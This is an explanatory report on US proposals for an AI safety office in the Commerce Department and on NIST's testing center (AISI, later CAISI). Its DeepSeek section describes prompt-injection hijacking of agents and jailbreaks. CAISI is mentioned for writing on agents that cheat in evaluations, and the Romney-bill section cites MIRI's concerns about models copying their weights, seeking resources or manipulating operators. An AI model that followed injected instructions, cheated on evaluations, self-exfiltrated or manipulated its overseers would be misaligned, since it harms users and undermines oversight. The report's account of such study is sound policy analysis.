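# US proposals for an AI safety office in the Commerce Department, and NIST's AI Safety Institute

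## What the Commerce Department and NIST do, and what an act of Congress can add

The United States government tests the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models through a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. No law created it, and a secretary of commerce could close it without a vote in Congress. Companies let it examine their models voluntarily. Since 2024, members of both parties have proposed to make the center permanent, to give it powers over AI developers, or to add a new office in the same department. By the start of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

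### Two agencies in one department

The Commerce Department deals with trade, business and economic data. Its head, the secretary of commerce, sits in the president's cabinet and oversees bureaus that do work as varied as counting the population, forecasting the weather and granting patents. Two of the department's bureaus matter for AI.

NIST is a laboratory agency founded in 1901. NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards, and it regulates no industry. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), it keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and many people credit it with setting American standards for data encryption, mobile phones and the internet. Much of what NIST produces is voluntary standards, which nobody has a legal duty to follow. A regulation has the force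 of law, and the government can punish a company that breaks it. A NIST standard can become binding if a legislature writes it into a statute or a buyer writes it into a contract. It then binds only those the statute or contract covers, and someone other than NIST enforces it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does police companies. It licenses exports with military uses, including advanced AI chips, and is led by an under secretary, who ranks below the secretary and the deputy secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the department's recent export decisions. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. On November 16, it issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. A week later, it added Megaspeed,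 a Singapore-based data center company, and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that American suppliers generally need a license to sell to.

Commerce can do all this because Congress gave it the authority, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can regulate where a statute authorizes it to, but no statute authorizes it to regulate AI models as such.

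### What the secretary can do without Congress

Under existing law and funding, the commerce secretary can open an office, rename it, choose its director and sign agreements with willing companies. CAISI has no power to require access to companies' models, but it has obtained considerable access voluntarily. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. The center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could thoroughly examine dangerous capabilities.

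However, the arrangement changes with the people in charge. The May agreements built on earlier ones, which the center and the companies had renegotiated to reflect directives from Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI plan. The center's name has changed again since then. On September 29, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses it. Most writing about the center predates this and calls it CAISI.

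A president can also direct agencies by executive order. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered them to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A later president can revoke such orders. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised.

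### What takes a statute

An agency may impose duties on a private company, including through binding rules, only where Congress has given it that authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a new under secretary of commerce would write regulations by the usual procedure of publishing a draft, taking public comments and issuing a final version. Three sets of rules would have 180-day deadlines, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). An agency also cannot create an offense or a fine without a statute. The bill would let the government seek civil or criminal penalties against a company that does not comply with its orders, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

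CAISI most obviously lacks the power to compel access to models. If a developer declines to hand over a model, or hands it over two days before launch, the center can do little but complain. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would make access mandatory. Commerce would write the regulations, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, would get access before release.

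Staffing is a less visible limit. Congress sets the pay scales and competitive hiring procedures for most federal employees, and AI companies pay far more. An agency needs statutory authority to hire engineers quickly or offer salaries closer to the industry's. Agencies can apply to use some existing authorities, but Congress can also give an office its own.

Congress can also codify an office by writing it into law, so that the executive branch alone cannot abolish it. This protects the office's existence better than its work. A secretary who dislikes the office can still leave the director's post vacant or give the staff other priorities, unless the statute specifies what the office must do and by when.

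A statute also determines how the head of an office is appointed. If the post requires Senate confirmation, the president's nominee takes office only after the Senate votes to approve the choice. For less senior officers, Congress may let the head of a department make the appointment alone. Trahan's office says the secretary of commerce would appoint the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, which is unusual for that rank.

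Finally, a federal statute can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter, which voluntary NIST guidance cannot do. Preemption can be broad or narrow, and it can expire. For example, a House draft of June 2026 would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

### Permission to spend, and money

Congress usually funds a program by first authorizing spending, often up to a stated amount and for stated years, and then appropriating the money. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), begins with "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury" and then lists exact dollar amounts, starting with $56,052,343,000 for Army pay and related costs. An authorizing bill has no such wording,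 and its figure is a ceiling, so the appropriations committees may provide less, or nothing.

After authorizing an AI office at Commerce, Congress would still have to fund it through the yearly spending bill that covers Commerce, Justice and science agencies. When Congress fails to pass a spending bill in time, it normally passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that continues roughly the previous year's funding and generally bars new programs. A newly authorized office could therefore exist in law for months with no budget of its own. Conversely, CAISI has run since 2023 on money that Congress gave NIST, although Congress has not authorized the center by name. An appropriations act can also reserve money for an office that no other statute mentions, but only for the year or years the act covers.

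### The proposals in order

A bill often starts as a discussion draft, a text that its sponsors circulate for comment before introducing it. It has no number and no legal standing. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House text dated June 2, 2026, carries that label and has a blank where the number would go. After introduction, a bill goes to one or more committees. A committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber, and most bills never get one.

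The table lists the main proposals that would put AI oversight in Commerce or give the department a central part in it.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | What Commerce would get | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Sens. Cantwell (D), Young (R) and others | AISI, written into law at NIST | Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024; lapsed January 2025 |
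| September 2024 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | Rep. Obernolte (R) and others | A NIST center for research and voluntary guidance | House Science Committee approved it in September 2024; lapsed January 2025 |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Sens. Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I), Hassan (D) | A new AI Safety Review Office | No vote; lapsed January 2025 |
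| Early 2026 | Future of AI Innovation Act, new version, S. 3952 | Members of the Senate Commerce Committee | NIST's center, written into law | Not enacted |
| June 2, 2026 | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | NIST's center, with a power to license private auditors | Discussion draft |
| June 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Rep. Obernolte (R) | A Center for AI Security and Innovation | House Science Committee approved it June 25, 2026 |
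| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | An under secretary for AI security; a power for the secretary to halt a model | Went to two House committees July 23, 2026; Trahan is revising it |
| November 10, 2026 | American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Authority to write rules for mandatory model reviews by the NSA | Went to two House committees |

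Of the bills from 2026, H.R. 9363 has the clearest record of progress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes it as a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) would give the secretary of commerce 60 days from enactment to establish the center. The FRONTIER Act would require far more of companies and has advanced less. It began with six sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

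Several senators have plans at an earlier stage. Crowell & Moring describe a July 2026 framework from Senator Mark Warner that includes a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models. They also describe a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would make developers report serious incidents promptly. In September, WLRN reported that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising an AI safety bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023.

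### The end of the 119th Congress

A bill lapses if the Congress that received it ends without enacting it. The three proposals from 2024 lapsed this way on January 3, 2025, and any bills the 119th Congress has not enacted will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors may reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again, even if a committee has already marked it up.

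Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is behind four of the proposals in the table. On November 24, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported that he hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new members arrive (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The article describes a Commerce center with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and less than five weeks remained at the start of December.

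Congress could also pass a proposal for an AI testing office as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy law. Members try to attach other bills to it because Congress nearly always passes it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had finished another, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Negotiations continued into the weeks after the election, and Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defense appropriations to "get resolved at the same time," according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. As of December 1, the AI measures that Lau and colleagues named as candidates for the final text were four bills on chip exports, none of which proposes an AI testing office.

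Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026, and will take over the committees when the 120th Congress convenes on January 3, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lau and colleagues give the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new chairs will decide which bills get a markup, and they can question Commerce officials whether or not any bill passes. WilmerHale, a law firm, predicts in its client alert *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that lawmakers may ask how the center's mission has changed since its two renamings and whether staff changes have hurt its capacity and independence.

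The change is already affecting the bills. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

Trump remains president, though, and in September he dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slower pace and for regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat were in favor, an override would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans for that too.

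## The AI Safety Institute and its successor: an office created without a statute

### An executive order and an announcement

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1 (NIST, 2023). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the announcement coincided with Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom.

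Some press accounts put the institute's start later than November 2023, when Commerce announced it. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), for example, gives the launch date as February 2024. On February 7 of that year, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser to Biden, as the first director, and Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, as chief technology officer. The confusion may come from NIST's notice that day, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which uses both "will be established" and "was established" in its opening paragraph.

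NIST needed no new powers for this job. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had already told it to support research on measuring AI systems and to help develop voluntary standards for them. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Raimondo could therefore, without asking Congress, set up a team inside NIST to do more of this kind of work, as long as she did not try to compel anyone.

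Under Biden's order, NIST was to write a companion to the framework that covered generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It was also to write guidance on watermarking such content and authenticating content made by people, start a program of guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI systems' capabilities, and create environments for testing those systems. Commerce made the institute central to this work and emphasized evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would also work with its counterparts in allied countries, especially the AI Safety Institute that the British government was setting up at the same time.

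NIST also invited outside organizations to join a consortium. Each member would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under which a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together. Members had to contribute resources such as expertise, models, data or space for visiting researchers. The consortium was for developing testing methods. Access to unreleased models came later, through separate agreements with individual developers.

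Congress first funded the institute in early 2024. The fiscal 2024 appropriations included $10 million to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

### How a voluntary test works

A developer and the center first sign a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what each side intends. The institute announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. Government and company researchers would then study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST announced no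 minimum time for a test and no definition of a major model, so the testing depended largely on what each company chose to send and when.

The developer then gives the evaluators access to the model, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none. An ordinary commercial model will usually refuse to help someone make a nerve agent. That refusal suggests the safeguard works, but it doesn't show how much dangerous knowledge the model contains, or what it would do for a user who got around the safeguard. Evaluators can measure this more directly by testing the unguarded version.

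Government staff run the tests, although other organizations may help to design them. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and develops methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It also uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions for comparing models. Some benchmarks are public, but others are kept private because a developer may train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and the score then overstates what the model can do.

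DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in late October 2026, came out of one of these collaborations. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, had signed a CRADA with the institute in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and synthesizing substances, where an answer could help either a legitimate chemist or someone intending harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

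Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 percent of the time. Scale also found large differences between how dangerous the models and human experts considered the questions. Even when a model recognized that a question could have a harmful use, it usually answered. These are Scale's own figures, and someone with an accurate answer to a chemistry question would still have more to do to build a working weapon. Still, the results suggest why the government would want to test knowledge and safeguards separately.

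Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, are less mature. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. He told the Associated Press, in a story Independent en Español published in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, that older methods would check only whether the agent had made the right booking. An evaluator who does not read every step could miss a serious mistake.

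After a test, the evaluators can tell the developer what they found and suggest improvements. In 2024 the institute planned to give this feedback jointly with its British counterpart, and late that year the two published reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Publication is optional. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, but far fewer reports are public, so outsiders cannot judge most of its work or see whether a developer acted on it.

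A company that declines to take part faces no fine and can release its model on schedule. CAISI can still test the model after release, either as any customer could or by downloading it if the developer has released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But any warning would then come too late to stop the release. CAISI also loses the chance to examine a version without safeguards, unless the weights are public.

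The companies have mostly cooperated. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI widened the arrangement in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The center also has partners outside the laboratories. NIST lists a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation of the models that agency buys for its USAi platform. Purchasing gives the government some leverage that a testing agreement lacks, since an agency can decline to buy a model it doubts.

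### From safety institute to standards center

When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the institute lost the document that had assigned its work. It did not have to close, because NIST still had its general authority and its appropriation, but its future was uncertain for some months. In February the administration included the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Probationary employees are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection, and the institute had many of them because it was barely a year old. Kelly left the same month. Institute staff were not invited to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety."

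Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided to keep the institute and change its purpose. At an awards ceremony on May 27, he said companies wanted a place to learn whether anyone had checked a model. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, in remarks that ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes. On June 3, he announced the new name in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

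In the statement, Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. This description is strange because the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and Lutnick kept its work voluntary. The assignments that the Commerce Department published in 2023 and 2025 show larger changes in which risks the center would study and how it would deal with other countries.

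| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Help to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines on security and help industry to develop voluntary standards |
| Evaluations | Evaluate the most advanced models and give researchers places to test emerging risks | Lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
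| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Rival countries' AI | No specific task | Assess its capabilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| International work | Align methods with allied institutes | Guard against burdensome foreign rules and secure American dominance of international standards |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

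The word "demonstrable" narrows the center's work. A model's ability to find software flaws or explain a chemical synthesis can be measured now in a laboratory. Its effects on employment or discrimination are harder to test that way, and the assignment does not mention them. It also does not explicitly mention losing control of an AI system. But the list of risks begins with "such as", so CAISI may study others, and it has since written about AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

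Technical cooperation with Britain also continued after the change of tone. NIST lists a joint exercise by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had dropped "safety" from its own name in 2025. It also reports on guidance from an international network for measuring advanced AI. The center can evidently compare test methods with foreign governments while opposing their regulation of American companies.

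The second renaming, in the autumn of 2026, changed much less. The center's NIST page lists the same six duties as Lutnick's statement, but with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", and "NIST staff" in place of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

### What CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the center published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because the company releases its models' weights. The evaluators tested three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

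NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of 13 performance benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Because that finding concerns only one American model, it supports a narrower conclusion than the claim in NIST's heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American models in general.

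The security results were starker. In one experiment, the evaluators gave agents a user's task and then exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

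A second experiment tested jailbreaking, the use of specially written prompts to get past a model's safeguards. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, and the American reference models with 8 percent. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The gap matters to a business that puts DeepSeek's model in a product, because customers might jailbreak it. It matters less for a determined criminal, who may be able to download the weights of either DeepSeek's model or an American open-weight model like gpt-oss and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

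CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve thousands of people or nobody, and people who use a closed model such as GPT-5 don't download it.

Lutnick presented the study as proof that "American AI dominates" and thanked Trump for it. A technical agency that has to compare its own country's products with a rival's will always invite some suspicion, and his endorsement adds to it. The numbers are still useful because readers can see which models the evaluators compared, and other researchers can repeat the tests that used public benchmarks.

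Later reports gave a less lopsided picture. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described that model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. In April 2026, the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it was now the most capable Chinese model. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the center placed it about eight months behind the American frontier.

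The evaluators placed 35 models on a single scale to compare them over time, using 16 benchmarks in cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They adapted a method from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a person's ability from questions of unequal difficulty. According to NIST, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points higher would solve it 75 percent of the time (3 to 1), and a model 400 points higher would solve it 90 percent of the time (9 to 1). A single score makes progress easy to follow, but it can hide differences in a model's abilities, such as strength in mathematics and weakness in cyber tasks.

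### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's order involved the government in testing more than any of his administration's earlier actions had, but kept participation optional. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the first of the order's two main parts concerning developers required agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. Agencies would use the results to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model."

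The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether its new model met the threshold. If the model did, the developer could give the government up to 30 days' access and consult officials on which "trusted partners" should also get it early. Early access was meant to let defenders, including companies that run critical infrastructure, find and repair weaknesses before more people had the model.

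The 30 days have caused some misunderstanding. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places them before a model's broader release. Taft's lawyers describe the order as placing them before the model's release to trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance (official approval before a release), so an agency cannot cite it as authority for either. Congress could still require either by law.

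CAISI has a modest role in the arrangement. NIST was among the agencies that had 60 days to act, alongside the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that assessments of covered models may build on evaluations CAISI has already done, but this does not put CAISI in charge. The new benchmarks are classified and concern cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI leads unclassified work and also examines biological and chemical risks. A developer could reasonably be unsure which office to contact first, even though Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact.

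The deadline for the framework was August 1 (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). On August 3, the White House said it had finished. It did not release the document, the tests it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy about cyber tests makes sense, because a developer who knows the questions can prepare a model for them. It is harder to see why the public should not know which agency does the testing or what participating companies agree to.

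In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the center for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

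The Associated Press's November report that the center had stopped publishing its research seems too sweeping. NIST's website has a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and recent guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence," a term the government adopted only at the end of September. The missing research appears to be mainly about the safety of American models, which Congress and the public have the most reason to ask about.

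### Directors, staff and money

CAISI had two changes of leadership between April and July 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported on April 23, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the administration had chosen Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and then abandoned the plan. The Associated Press reported that the center hired a director that month and dismissed him within days, but did not name him. Mitchell's article at first said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew that statement, so it is unclear whether he lost only the directorship.

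Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over in April and lasted three months. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass confirmed his resignation on July 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would be acting director. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier. He had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. In early November he was still doing both jobs.

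The CAISI director has no fixed term or legal protection and does not need Senate confirmation. The commerce secretary can therefore fill the post quickly, which helps in a field that changes monthly, but can also remove a director just as quickly or leave the post empty. Agreements with developers depend partly on personal trust, particularly when companies hand over unreleased models, and frequent changes of director make that trust harder to build.

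The center has also lost staff, according to the Associated Press. It receives $10 million a year, the same amount Congress provided to set up the institute in fiscal 2024, before it had tested any models under an agreement. Britain's institute has about eight times as much. A small team can do good work on a few models, especially if companies and other agencies lend their expertise. It will have more trouble testing every major release in several fields while also writing guidance, following Chinese developers and replacing employees who leave. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, and Congress is still arguing over how much to provide.

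By November it was also unclear whom the center answered to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on November 8. They requested anonymity because they feared retaliation against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

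Critics worry that political officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think a center closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps a larger budget. Both could be right. The news story calls CAISI an independent division of Commerce, but that independence rests on custom, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary. No statute forbids the White House to ask for the center's findings or requires the center to publish them first.

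The president has created another body with a say in AI policy. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force," which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its other members include the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats AI safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

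The companies are also arranging more of their own checks. Several signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that provides for internal and external reviews. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testers should do if the largest developers set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. A private evaluator depends on the developer for access, and the developer can end that access if it dislikes the results. CAISI has the same weakness while its access is voluntary, but it can draw on classified knowledge and other agencies' expertise that a private firm would struggle to match.

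## The AI Safety Review Office proposed by Senator Romney and colleagues in 2024

CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In April 2024, four months before the center (then AISI) announced its first testing agreements, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed a stricter system, in which developers of the most powerful models would need a federal license to release them. In December, they and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, outside NIST, and the head of the office could forbid a company to release a model.

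### The senators' framework and the choice of Commerce

The plan began as a letter to Chuck Schumer and the three other senators who led the Senate's work on AI. In the letter, which Senator Jack Reed (2024) posted on his website, Romney and his colleagues focused on the danger that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the necessary information online, but they worried that a model would gather it in one place and explain it to someone without training. They also cited testimony from a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond.

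Their framework would involve the government at three points. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would notify the government before they started training a frontier model, and would build in safeguards. Developers would also need a license to release the model. The license could come in tiers, so that a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers.

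The senators listed four possible homes for this work:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks
- the Commerce Department, which could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security
- the Energy Department, which has supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience with classified information
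- a new agency, because the risks did not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction

The senators did not rank these options in the letter or explain their choice of Commerce when they announced the bill. The reason is probably in the letter's brief description of the department. They wanted to regulate chip sales and cloud computing as well as models, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security already controlled chip exports. President Biden's 2023 order also required developers to report to Commerce on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an office there could take over an existing reporting channel. The senators also kept part of the CFIUS idea by proposing that their Commerce office be required to coordinate with eight agencies, including the Energy Department.

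### Which models and risks the bill covers

The bill, U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), defines a "covered frontier" model as one that meets three conditions. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations. It must be either general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. Users in the United States must also have access to it.

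The last test covers foreign developers who offer their models to Americans. It is badly drafted, because most of the bill's duties apply before release, when no user has access to the model. The sponsors presumably meant models that a developer intended to offer in the United States, but the definition has no such wording.

The definition of a developer is also broad. It includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further for a particular purpose). A ten-person company that adapted a very large open-weight model for hospitals might therefore have to run the same evaluation as the model's original developer before selling its version. The senators said in the bill's opening section that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market, but this definition could keep out small companies that build on other people's models.

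Only Congress could change the 10^26 figure, though the secretary of commerce would recommend changes at least every two years based on what models could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, had warned about this in its comments on the framework and wanted the regulator itself to be able to change the number quickly. It pointed out that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 operations to train, an equally capable model would take only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold.

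MIRI's main criticism was that the framework focused on people misusing AI. MIRI wanted developers to also test for what it called model autonomy. Its examples included a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another computer, or manipulates the people operating it. These things could happen during training or internal testing, without any ill-intentioned user.

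The sponsors added radiological risks to the bill but did not take up this suggestion. The bill forbids the office to require evaluations for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could require a test of a model's hacking skill, which would be relevant to some of MIRI's cases, but probably not a test of whether the model was inclined to hack without instructions. It would have to study other dangers and report on them to Congress within three years of enactment and at least every two years after that, but it would need a new law to act on what it found.

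### The under secretary and the staff

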